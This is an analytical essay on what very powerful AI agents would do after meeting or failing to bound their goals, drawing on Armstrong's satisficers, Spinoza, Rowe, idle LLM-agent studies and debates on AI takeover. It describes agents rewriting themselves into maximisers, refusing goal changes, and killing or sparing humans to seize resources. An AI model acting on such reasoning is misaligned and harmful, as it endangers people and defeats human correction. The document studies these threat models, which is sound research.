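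### Agents that accept "good enough"

Another kind of cut-off is a level of success at which the agent, called a satisficer, is content to stop. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of a satisficer that values each paperclip at 1 and has a target expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, it has met its target, and it does not try to fill the universe with paperclips or keep recounting the ones it has.

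Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program might not remain a satisficer. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes does not, so giving the task to a maximiser yields an expected result at least as good. If reaching the target needs a complicated plan and rewriting the program is easy, the satisficer could turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser work out the plan. He concludes that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximisers unless their programmers manage to ban every variant of this trick.

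A commenter described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, whose target is 9 paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, he offers her 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is only 8.5. If she became a maximiser before the game started, she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expected total to 9.

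Sally's difficulty depends on the coin. If she had absolute power, she could guarantee 9 paperclips without changing herself. Armstrong's argument therefore gives an all-powerful satisficer no particular reason to become a maximiser, but no reason to refrain either, because becoming one would also meet the target. A satisficer's goal rules out much less than the million-paperclip agent's, since either 9 paperclips or a universe full of them would be acceptable.

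Armstrong later came to think that this vagueness was the real problem with satisficers. He describes an agent that can meet its target by pressing a button to make a single paperclip. The agent could press the button and stop, but it could also write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction or have the universe turned into cream cheese before pressing it. People expect a satisficer to do only the minimum required, but nobody has told the agent to do that.

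One possible fix is to require that the agent's expected utility never fall below the target after first reaching it. A commenter on Armstrong's first post points out that the agent would then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, so that no bad news could lower its expected utility. This behavior is probably the closest to what the idleness claim predicts, but it would result from the exact wording of the agent's goal.

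Another commenter asks what the target should apply to. Armstrong's agent applies it to the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which gives an average of ten but almost certainly leaves it with none. We could avoid this by counting at most nine paperclips in each outcome before taking the average. The gamble would then be worth almost nothing, and the agent would make nine paperclips. But Armstrong calls such an agent a maximiser with a bounded utility function, one that cannot exceed a certain value. It would have the same reason as the million-paperclip agent to keep checking.

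### Beings that lack nothing

Long before AI, people argued about whether an all-powerful being would have anything to do. In the appendix to Part I of his *Ethics*, published in 1677, Spinoza claimed that if God acted for an end, he would want something he lacked, and that a perfect being lacks nothing. Spinoza was attacking the belief that nature has purposes. He still thought God was active, because he held that everything follows necessarily from God's nature. If his argument applied to a powerful agent, it would show only that the agent had no purposes, and we would still have to work out what it did.

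Aquinas had answered the same objection four centuries earlier in the *Summa Theologiae*. He wrote that only an imperfect agent acts out of need. In his view, God acts to share his goodness and gains nothing by it, so he is the only perfectly generous giver.

Aquinas's reply suits the million-paperclip agent quite well, although the agent is not generous. Its utility function ranks states of the world, and the number assigned to an outcome is not a benefit the agent receives. The agent could make paperclips without needing them, just as a person can plant an oak that will not give shade until after she dies.

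Spinoza knew of replies like this one. He answered that nothing except God existed before the creation, so God must still have lacked whatever he set out to create. But lacking something in this sense only means that it does not exist yet. An agent that could make a million paperclips but has not started lacks them in this sense, so it has a reason to act. If lacking something instead means having an unmet need, the agent can act without lacking anything. The argument fails in both senses until the agent has its paperclips and is certain of keeping them.

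Schopenhauer thought that getting what we want does not make us happy for long. In *The World as Will and Representation* he compares life to a pendulum that swings between pain and boredom. We suffer while we want something, and we become bored soon after we get it. But a bored person still wants something to do. The million-paperclip agent would not have that desire unless it had started with it.

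Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what would give people a purpose if technology had solved all their problems. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Lederman calls such a world "post-instrumental", because people would no longer need to work to meet anybody's needs. He discusses Bostrom's suggestion that even loving parents might stop raising their own children, since a machine would be better at teaching them and would never lose its temper. Lederman finds it hard to say whether Bostrom is right, but thinks that parents and children could love each other anyway. He accepts that the end of needed work would be a real loss, but thinks that friendship, art and other good things could more than make up for it.

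One of his examples is Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who wrote a popular post in 2021 praising "lying flat". After failing to find a job that left him time for himself, Luo gave up work, cycled to Tibet and back, and read philosophy. He spent his time on things he wanted to do, although his way of life sounds like idleness.

Lederman also discusses the philosopher Bernard Suits, who in 1978 defined games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Lederman counts learning a piano piece and training for a marathon as games in this sense, and thinks such projects could give people a purpose when nothing needs doing. An all-powerful agent could have such projects too. If it wanted to climb a mountain by its own effort, the outcome it wanted would include the climb, so it could not just appear at the summit and would have to limit its own strength on the way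 up. An observer might mistake it for a fairly weak agent struggling to climb.

### Whether a superintelligence would get bored

Some people expect a powerful agent to give up its goals out of boredom. In *How Quickly Will Superintelligences Get Bored?*, Harris (2015) guesses that a machine somewhere between ten and twenty-five times as intelligent as a human would understand the universe so well that it would get bored. It might look for other universes or become an artist. But if reality has limits, Harris wonders whether the machine would just contemplate it or shut itself off.

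Harris also argues that machines will not share our urge to conquer and consume, because we got it from biology and they won't have biological drives. This weakens his own prediction, since our dislike of monotony may come from biology too. And a machine with the goal of making paperclips might learn everything about the universe without having made any.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to a similar objection in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that is trying to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible, and readers who expect it to get bored. They answer that an AI would not feel boredom by default, and that if it did, different things would bore it than bore humans. They say that humans enjoy novelty because of their biology and ancestry, whereas the AI's actions don't depend on what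 is fun. This is a good reason not to assume that the AI would get bored, but it does not show that nobody will build one that does. Yudkowsky and Soares also give little support for their view that an AI is "vanishingly unlikely" to care about fun.

The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou's Scientific American article *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?* gives a better argument for machine boredom. He describes boredom by its function, which is to alert an agent that its situation isn't engaging enough and push it to do something else. Without boredom, an agent that learns for itself might study the same fact again and again or sit without any plan. Some AI researchers have therefore tried to build boredom into their systems. Elpidorou considers boredom in future machines likely enough to worry about, though he doesn't claim it is inevitable.

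If Elpidorou is right, boredom is useful because it makes an agent drop activities that are getting it nowhere. A cube-making agent with this mechanism might abandon a slow method of making cubes, but it wouldn't necessarily stop wanting cubes. It might stop if its designers had made engagement one of its final goals, but then that goal would have been there from the start. An agent with absolute power would also have little left to learn, so it might not need the mechanism. Elpidorou also fears that bored machines, rather than sitting idle, would do something destructive, as bored people sometimes do. His examples include people who set fire to forests and one who stole a tank.

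### Language-model agents without a task

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers can turn one into an agent by giving it tools, such as the ability to read and write files. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have left such agents running without a task. None of the agents had much power or had completed a goal it cared about, so the studies provide very little evidence about what a powerful agent would do after it had succeeded. They do show some of what can direct an agent when its instructions leave almost everything open.

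In the largest of these studies, the agents mostly read. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, placed ten models in four simulated public-service offices, including a hospital planning its ward staffing. Each office was a set of files containing records and unresolved problems, and nothing changed unless the agent changed it. In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns, the agents received an open-ended prompt such as "Do what you want." They looked at the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3%, they reached the turn or time limit without writing a file. Kozachek and Srivastava call these runs idle, although the agents kept reading, often the same files. In another 600 runs, the researchers asked for a short summary of the files, and the agents produced something in 86.0%.

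In 32.4% of the open-ended runs the agent said it needed an instruction, so this was not the idleness of an agent that has everything it wants. The software gave it no way to ask, and Kozachek and Srivastava acknowledge that the study therefore counts wanting to ask a question as inaction. The models also differed widely. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything in those runs, while Apertus-8B did in 90.0% of them, though in more than half of its runs it wrote only boilerplate. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a similar lack of initiative in agents that ran for a long time and talked to people and to each other. At first they did almost nothing except react. As more agents joined, they reacted more to one another but still started very little.

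Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, saw much more activity with a different set-up. He ran each of six models three times, for ten cycles per run, and restarted the agent automatically after every response. In seven of the 18 runs the agent set itself a project, in four it experimented on its own thinking, and in seven it developed theories about its own nature. One agent running OpenAI's o3 outlined how ant colonies behave, invented a search algorithm based on "negative pheromones" and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the code by reasoning and found four bugs.

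The two OpenAI models worked on projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 explored its own nature in all three of its runs. Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design. If so, training determined what the instructions left open. But the instructions also described the agent as designed for continuous exploration and said it had to choose what to explore, which would discourage it from doing nothing.

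In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 a simulated island to live on for 30 hours each. The island contained twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and it reset every hour, though the agents kept their notes. The agents built towers, bowled the rock at cubes arranged like pins and tested how far they could throw things. One agent drew a picture on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking a list of its earlier pictures so that it could draw something new. A file in each agent's workspace described it as curious and easily bored, so the researchers had partly asked for a dislike of repetition. They also ran five agents without this file to test how much the behavior depended on it.

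Some of the agents rested. One arranged blocks into a spiral galaxy, wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and then answered each new prompt with a single full stop. The software told agents to continue whenever they stopped, so this was about as close to doing nothing as the agent could get.

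## Goals with no best outcome

The million-paperclip agent has many best outcomes, but the paperclip maximiser has none once we remove every limit on what it can make. Suppose it can make any finite number of paperclips, n, and its utility function is u(n) = n. Whatever number it makes, it could have made one more, which it would have valued more. The earlier argument about absolute power needed a highest utility, but this agent has none, so it cannot choose a best outcome. Yudkowsky noticed the same difficulty with people, since someone with unlimited power could always create more of them. The reward agent also faces it if its signal can always go higher.

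If we added an infinite stock of paperclips as one more outcome, its utility under u(n) = n would have to be larger than every number.

Gambling does not give the agent a best option either. In the St Petersburg game, it would toss a coin until it got heads, then make 2 paperclips if that took one toss, 4 if it took two, 8 if it took three, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected number of paperclips (half of 2, a quarter of 4, and so on), so the expected number is infinite. The agent would therefore prefer this gamble to any fixed number of paperclips. But doubling every prize would give it more paperclips however the coin fell. Half the time, the agent would also get only 2 paperclips and would then prefer to play again.

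### A ceiling the agent never reaches

A paperclip maximiser can have no best outcome even if its utility function is bounded. Suppose its utility is u(n) = 1 − 1/n when it has n paperclips, and −1 when it has none. Its utility can never exceed 1, but one more paperclip always increases it.

| Paperclips | Utility | Gain from one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | about 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | about 1 in a million |
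| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | about 1 in a trillion |

The bound greatly changes how the agent gambles. The St Petersburg game now has an expected utility of 2/3, so the agent values it no more than three paperclips for certain. But the agent still has no best outcome, because each extra paperclip adds some utility and the total never reaches 1. Both utility functions rank more paperclips above fewer, so the bound doesn't help an agent that can have any outcome for certain.

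A ceiling at least gives some meaning to "nearly as good as possible". An agent that makes n paperclips falls 1/n short of the ceiling, so it must make at least 1,000 to come within 0.001 of it. Infinitely many numbers meet that condition, and all of them are acceptable.

### When to drink the wine

In a 1983 article quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever instead of eventually going bad. Whichever day we choose to drink it, the wine would have been better a day later. Each decision to wait therefore looks sensible, but if we always wait, we never drink the wine, which is worse than drinking it on the first day.

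Pollock came to think that real-world planning seldom has a best option either. *Against Optimality* describes an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Going to office 1 is slightly better than going to office 2. But going to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than just going to office 1, and going to office 1 and then recharging is better still. We can nearly always improve a plan by adding another useful errand, so hardly any plan beats all its competitors. Pollock proposes that an agent adopt any change that improves its overall plan, follow the best plan it has found when it has to act, and keep looking for improvements. He distinguishes this from satisficing, because a satisficer would keep a plan that met its target even after finding a better one.

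This is good advice for a planetary rover, which has to take shelter before a sandstorm arrives whether or not it has finished planning. An agent with absolute power may have no such deadline. If revising its plans had no downside, it might put off drinking the wine forever.

Paperclips are easier than wine in this respect, because making some now does not stop the agent from making more later. The maximiser could follow Pollock's advice by making one paperclip every second forever, and then it would never run out of things to do, contrary to the idleness claim. But it could also make two every second, or double its stock every second, so it has no best rate of production.

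### Creating a world when a better one is possible

Philosophers of religion have argued about the same kind of choice. Leibniz believed God created the best of all possible worlds. *God's problem of multiple choice* (2005) quotes his claim that if there had been no best world, God would not have created any. Aquinas thought instead that for any world, God could create a better one.

Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, argues that if Aquinas was right about this, no perfectly good, all-powerful and all-knowing being created the world. His argument depends on the principle, which he calls Principle B, that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, then a morally better being is possible. But no being could be morally better than a perfect one. So if every world has a better alternative, whoever creates a world is not perfect. Rowe thinks a perfect being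 could not avoid this problem by creating nothing, because it is better to create a good world than none.

Rowe agrees with the reply that we cannot blame a creator for failing to create the best world if there is no such thing, but he objects that the creator could have made a better world than it did. He imagines a creator who surveys the endless series of good worlds and deliberately picks number 1, in which perhaps some lower animal feels a single moment of pleasure. The lack of a best world would be a poor defence of this choice, just as the lack of a largest possible number of paperclips would be a poor defence for a maximiser that made one and stopped.

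*How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, 1994) had already defended such a creator with a story about a good and all-powerful being called Jove. Jove sets aside any world that fails certain standards, for example because some of its inhabitants' lives are not worth living. He numbers the rest from 1 upwards in order of goodness and builds a device that picks a number at random, and it picks 777. A second creator, Juno, uses an identical device and gets 999. Her world is better than Jove's, but only because she was luckier, so we should not think her a better person.

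A third creator, Thor, chooses world 888 without a device because it is better than 777. If his principle is never to create a world when a better one is available, he must also reject 888 and every world after it. He would then create nothing, which is far worse than using the device. The Howard-Snyders also consider a creator who rules out some of the lowest-numbered worlds before he presses the button. He would always have just as much reason to rule out more, so he would never press it.

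Rowe answers that Thor does not need such a strict principle. Suppose Thor rejects worlds 1 to 800 as not good enough when he can do better, and picks at random from the rest. Jove would have accepted world 1, so Thor has the higher standard, and Rowe concludes that Thor is the better being. Thor would still accept a lower world if he could do no better. Rowe compares this to his own rule for apples. He never comes home with Jonathans when he could have had Galas, but he would rather have a Jonathan than no apple.

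It is hard to explain why a cut-off falls where it does. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996), in *The Real Problem of No Best World*, raised this objection to an earlier version of Rowe's answer, in which Thor would accept nothing below 888. If his reason is that 888 is better than 887, he has the same reason to prefer 889 to 888. If he has no reason, his choice is as arbitrary as Jove's. Some principles stop at a definite point, such as a refusal to create lives that are not worth living, but Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder see no reason to think there is an endless supply of such principles, each stricter than the last. Rowe replies that different creators could apply one principle with higher and higher standards, and that an endless series of principles would be odd but not impossible.

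*God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds* (2006) reports Rowe's admission that he is "far from proving" Principle B. It also finds an ambiguity in his phrase "less good". An act can be less good because its result is worse or because the agent chose badly. If every possible result has a better alternative, a creator could always have got a better result, however well it chose. This seems a serious problem for Principle B, although it doesn't make the choice of world 1 look any better.

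The question about the cut-off also applies to a paperclip maximiser. Its preference for more paperclips gives it a reason to choose 888 over 887, but can never give it a reason to stop at 888. We do not have to decide whether Thor is better than Jove, because nobody expects a paperclip maximiser to be morally perfect.

### Ways to settle on a number

If the maximiser does settle on a number of paperclips, something other than its goal must explain why it chose that one. It might have a threshold, such as a billion, but that threshold is an addition to its goal, and every larger number also meets it. If the agent still prefers more paperclips above the threshold, there is still no best number for it to choose. If it no longer cares about more once it has a billion, it now has a goal it can complete.

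Coming within 0.001 of a ceiling is also a rather arbitrary threshold. The function 1,000 − 1,000/n represents exactly the same preferences as 1 − 1/n, even under risk, because it differs only in using smaller units. But an agent using it would need a million paperclips, instead of a thousand, to come within 0.001 of the ceiling.

Choosing at random requires a set of probabilities. The Howard-Snyders do not explain how Jove's device works, but it could not give every number the same chance. There are endlessly many numbers, so any equal positive chance would add up to more than 1, and a chance of zero would add up to 0. The device therefore has to favour some numbers over others. The maximiser would prefer a device that picks a billion on average to one that picks a million, so it would have no best device either. Jove could use another device to choose the device, but then he would need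 a way to choose that one. The Howard-Snyders suggest that he might pick one for no reason, but they admit that he could have picked world 777 the same way, without building anything.

Discounting the future means valuing an outcome less the longer it is delayed, at some chosen rate. This gives us a best time to drink the wine. Suppose the wine's quality on day n is n, and each day of delay reduces its present value to us by 10%. Its value is then n × 0.9ⁿ, which is highest on days 9 and 10, at about 3.49. If each day reduces the value by only 1%, the best days are 99 and 100. When we should drink depends on the rate, which we can't work out from facts about the wine.

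The same method fails for the maximiser because it can make any number of paperclips today. However little it cares about tomorrow, it still has no best number for today. We could discount each extra paperclip, so that the first is worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. But the total would approach 2 without reaching it, just as 1 − 1/n never reaches 1.

If there are only finitely many possible outcomes, the problem is solved without any change to the agent's preferences. If the largest possible number of paperclips is N, the maximiser makes N, whether its utility function is n or 1 − 1/n. Tarsney's assumption that there are finitely many outcomes has this effect. It is a claim about the world that may be true, but nobody could learn it from the agent's goal. Rowe also arrives at a limit of this kind, arguing that if a perfect creator exists, there must be a best possible world and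 we must be living in it, which he expects few people to believe.

### Paperclips or staples

The indifference claim, taken literally, is true of a paperclip maximiser with unlimited power, because its goal does not determine how many paperclips there will be. This is partly due to its power. If it had enough steel for only 5,000 paperclips and no way to get more, it would make 5,000. While it was weak, it always had a best option, so whatever now makes it stop at a particular number would have had no effect.

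But its goal still ranks any two numbers of paperclips. Another agent might want as many staples as possible. If each agent used a copy of Jove's device to decide how many to make, and both devices picked 777, one agent would make 777 paperclips and the other would make 777 staples. They would also disagree if they had to choose between a world with a billion paperclips and no staples and a world with a billion staples and no paperclips.

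The two agents could still end up with the same world. Neither cares what else exists, so if each would accept any world with at least a billion of its own item, both would accept a world with a billion paperclips and a billion staples. Suppose the only change they could then make was to give up one paperclip for a million more staples. If both still preferred more to less, the staple agent would make the trade and the paperclip agent would refuse.

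## When power is vast but finite

An agent far stronger than everyone else but still bound by physics has near-absolute power at most. Its actions involve trade-offs again, which give it reasons to prefer some ways of meeting its goal to others. A paperclip maximiser also has a best possible outcome again, because it can reach only a finite amount of matter.

### What physics still limits

Nothing travels faster than light. The Sun is 8 light-minutes away and the next nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away, according to *On eating the sun* (2025), an essay on the Sun as raw material for computers. An agent on Earth that sent an order to Proxima Centauri would wait eight and a half years for a reply. Because the universe is expanding, more distant galaxies become unreachable over time, so an agent that wants as much matter as possible loses some by waiting.

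Energy is limited too. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, so an agent that wants a lot of energy or mass will probably start there.

Even thinking takes resources. The essay cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who found that the maximum number of calculations a computer can do each second is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. A plan made up of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions has about 10³⁰¹ versions. A computer as heavy as the Sun that examined 10⁵⁰ versions per second per kilogram would get through about 10¹⁰⁰ in a trillion years. The agent therefore has to take shortcuts and may miss the best plan. It uses its goals to rank the plans it considers, but its search method affects which plans those are.

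Some things are hard to predict however clever the agent is. Weather is chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially and detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and a million times more precisely by about 40. An agent can often avoid the problem by choosing plans that work in any weather, such as keeping its paperclips in a vault.

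Rival agents may limit a powerful agent more than any of this. Two agents that want the same steel for different purposes cannot both get what they want unless one defers, as the friends ordering pizza did.

### From a tonne of steel to 10²⁰ stars

If a paperclip weighs a gram, the million-paperclip agent needs one tonne of steel. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms and is roughly a third iron, enough for about 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips. The Sun could supply at most 2 × 10³³, and the agent would first have to turn the Sun's hydrogen and helium into iron. At the largest scale, suppose the agent can reach a billion galaxies, each with a hundred billion stars like the Sun, or 10²⁰ stars in all.

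| Agent | With a planet | With a star | With 10²⁰ stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million-paperclip agent | Has its paperclips, with a little doubt | Slightly less doubt | Slightly less again |
| Paperclip maximiser | 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips | 2 × 10³³ | 2 × 10⁵³ |
| Reward agent, signal with a maximum | Has its maximum, with some risk of losing it | Slightly less risk | Slightly less again |
| Reward agent, signal with no maximum | An enormous number | A far larger one | A far larger one again |

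The goals that can be finished are trivial at every scale in the table, except that the agent can always do a little more checking and guarding. The open-ended goals never become trivial, even for the agent whose reward has no maximum, because it has to store its reward signal in memory. A 64-bit memory can hold a number up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and each additional bit doubles that, so the agent can always use more memory.

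### The Earth's share of the sunlight

Suppose an agent plans to surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. It could leave a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth. Seen from the Sun, 150 billion metres away, the Earth is a disc 6.4 million metres in radius. Dividing the area of that disc by the area of a sphere around the Sun at that distance gives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

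In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky disputes the view that superintelligences would leave us alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He could spend that much on a cookie "if he wanted to", but so could plenty of people with far less money.

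Suppose the agent's utility is the fraction of the Sun's output that it collects, plus a weight w if humanity survives. If it takes all the sunlight and we die, its utility is 1. If it leaves the gap, its utility is 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + w. If leaving the gap has no other downside for the agent, it spares us when w is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and takes all the sunlight when w is smaller. An agent that doesn't care about us at all has a w of zero, so it takes all the sunlight.

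An agent with absolute power would give up nothing by sparing us, so it would spare us if it gave our survival any positive weight. If the weight were zero, our survival would depend on how the agent breaks ties. If the weight were negative, which amounts to spite, the agent would kill us.

A gap would create other problems. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that collectors closer to the Sun than we are have to orbit faster than the Earth, so a gap would not stay in line with us by itself. Heat from the collectors would also cook the Earth unless the agent aimed it elsewhere.

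Keeping people alive takes far less energy than Earth receives from the Sun. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Earth receives 4.5 ten-billionths of that output. An agent willing to leave us more than the first share but less than the second might keep us in a shelter and let the forests freeze.

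In the comments on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, readers objected to the comparison with Arnault. One pointed out that he has given large sums to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another replied that rich people give for their own purposes, which is Yudkowsky's point. A third thought the example unfair because we would be asking only to keep what we already have, not for a gift. That difference would matter to many people, but not to an agent that ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, unless it also aimed to respect what others already have.

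Trade might not protect us either. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example of hot dogs and buns, trade saves one hour of work for the more productive country and five hours for the other. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It does not show that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking the other's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them.

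### What it means to care a little

The threshold of 4.5 ten-billionths applies to an agent that values output linearly, so that twice as many paperclips are twice as good. If its utility from n paperclips were instead 1 − 1/n, and it could make 10³³ of them, leaving the gap would lower its utility by only 4.5 × 10⁻⁴³, and almost any concern for us would outweigh that.

The reward agent without a maximum is at the other extreme. If the Sun's whole output could power 10⁴⁰ bits of memory, the gap would leave the agent with 4.5 × 10³⁰ fewer bits, and losing even one bit halves the largest signal it can store. It would spare us only if it valued our survival about as much as everything else it could have.

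An agent may also place a fixed value on our survival. Suppose it values our survival as much as a trillion paperclips. For an agent with one factory, that is a lot. But making a gram of steel takes roughly 20,000 joules today, so an agent that captured all the sunlight falling on the Earth could power the production of nearly nine trillion paperclips a second. It would give up that sunlight for only about a tenth of a second to keep us alive. Its goals are the same as before, but sparing us now means giving up far more paperclips. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* similarly distinguishes between caring a little and caring enough. An AI willing to pay a dollar for your survival would let you die if it were taking the Earth apart, because your air and food would then cost much more than a dollar.

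### Soares, Christiano and the cost of sparing us

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humanity. By a calculation that Soares admits he had not checked for years, burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, and the AI could do both. It would also have a reason to get rid of people who might build a rival superintelligence. Soares accepts that an AI that liked having us around would not kill us, just as we still keep horses because some of us like them. But he thinks that getting an AI to care about us even slightly is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

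Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered in the comments that Soares should have used numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Keeping the Earth livable would probably delay its expansion by about a month, and an advanced civilisation could protect itself against us using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He argued that even a tiny preference about whether we live would outweigh such small gains. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or even on treating fictional characters well. He expected most minds to have messy preferences, and saw no good reason to be confident that an AI's would include nothing in our favour.

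Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no concern for us. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but it might then build an improved copy and let the originals die. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness has many details, and a very different mind would probably fill them in differently. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith distinguishes niceness from wanting the world to contain a certain pattern. Existing creatures are unlikely to fit the pattern, so an agent that wants only the pattern would get rid of them. He calls an agent nice if it could safely kill everyone it meets but doesn't, even though their goals differ from its own.

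Carl Shulman, who mostly agreed with Christiano, added that people care whether they will die, so it matters whether a prediction of near-certain death is true. He also responded to the worry about a second superintelligence, saying that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each human. He thought the guards would use little energy compared with our bodies.

Both sides agree that an AI with no concern for us would kill us if it had the power and a use for our resources. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have some small preference in our favour, and what form that preference would take. Both sides think the AI's goals would still matter. Christiano's figures imply that they matter more, because the fewer resources an AI would give up by sparing us, the smaller the preference that could decide whether it does.

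Messy preferences can also work against us. MIRI's essay suggests that if an AI's utility function had a hundred pieces, at least one would probably be open-ended, which would be enough to make it want the whole Sun. Suppose the million-paperclip agent also wants staples, and using the Sun's entire output to make them would give it a millionth of a unit of utility. While it was weak, it might never have made a staple. Once it has its paperclips, its interest in staples gives it a reason to enclose the Sun. But the sunlight that reaches the Earth is now worth only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ units of utility to it, so a weight of 10⁻¹⁵ on our survival would save us. What happened to the Sun and to us would then depend on two preferences too weak to have shown in the agent's earlier behaviour.

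### Sparing people during a takeover

These losses are small if the agent has already won. An AI that is still fighting for control may have much stronger reasons to kill people, and Christiano thought this was a more likely cause of mass death than indifference. If powerful AIs were at war with each other, the one that expanded a few days sooner might end up with a much larger share of everything. A weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or find it hard to make people harmless without killing them. Soares expected any fight over resources to be short, because he thought a single AI could easily gain a decisive lead.

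Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of winning control of the Sun if it kills everyone, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. If it values the Sun's output at 1, as in the earlier calculation, sparing us lowers its expected utility by 0.05. It would have to care about us roughly a hundred million times as much to spare us as to leave the gap. Even if killing us raised its chance of winning by only one in a million, sparing us would take about 2,200 times as much concern for us as leaving the gap.

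Killing people can also backfire on an AI. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself as well. Until it could manage without us, it would benefit from sparing us, whatever it felt about us.

Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as speculative and low-effort, that keeping people alive would delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of its eventual resources. He puts the chance that an AI would be at least slightly motivated to do so at 85%. He sees about a 20% chance that this motivation would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient, was racing other AIs, or never got round to it. Including deaths during the takeover, he expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs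 seize power, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

One commenter, who put the chance of slight concern for people at only 10–15%, gave an example of how it might work. In it, an AI loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills, gains 10 if people get to use a star, and gains 1,000 if it uses the star itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as much utility as giving up eight million stars, so it would delay its expansion to avoid killing them. But it would never give us a star, so we would survive with hardly any influence over the future.

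In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects that people would fight back, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. His objection bears more on which outcomes are likely than on how much the AI's goals matter. An AI facing dangerous resistance would need a stronger reason to spare its opponents.

### When an AI's goals are almost right

An AI might have goals very similar but not identical to ours. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future could lose nearly all its worth if the agent shaping it lacked just one of our values. For example, an agent that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever.

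*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents an early mathematical model of the problem. A person cares about several features of the world, but the robot's goal mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. The paper proves that if the robot settles into a final state, every feature missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature that its goal does mention.

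Their second theorem shows that every incomplete goal leads to disaster for the person if two conditions hold. Pushing any feature to an extreme must eventually lower her utility, because of what it takes from the other features, and the features missing from the goal must be able to fall far enough.

They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and none can fall below 0. The designers tell the system to raise only the first two. This can increase the total at first, up to a maximum of 20 when all four scores are 5. But the system carries on until the first two are about 7.1 and the others are 0, which brings the total down to about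 14.1, below the original 16.

The harm depends on scarcity. If each score could rise to 10 without affecting the others, the system would raise revenue and engagement to 10 and gain nothing by lowering variety or well-being. The total could then be 34. But the system would have no reason to protect variety or well-being either, so those scores would depend on how it broke ties.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by changing the robot's goal at regular intervals. This is a reasonable way to manage a website but would not work on an agent strong enough to refuse the change. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists later research on such stand-in goals, including a study by Gao and colleagues of what happens as a system pursues one harder and harder.

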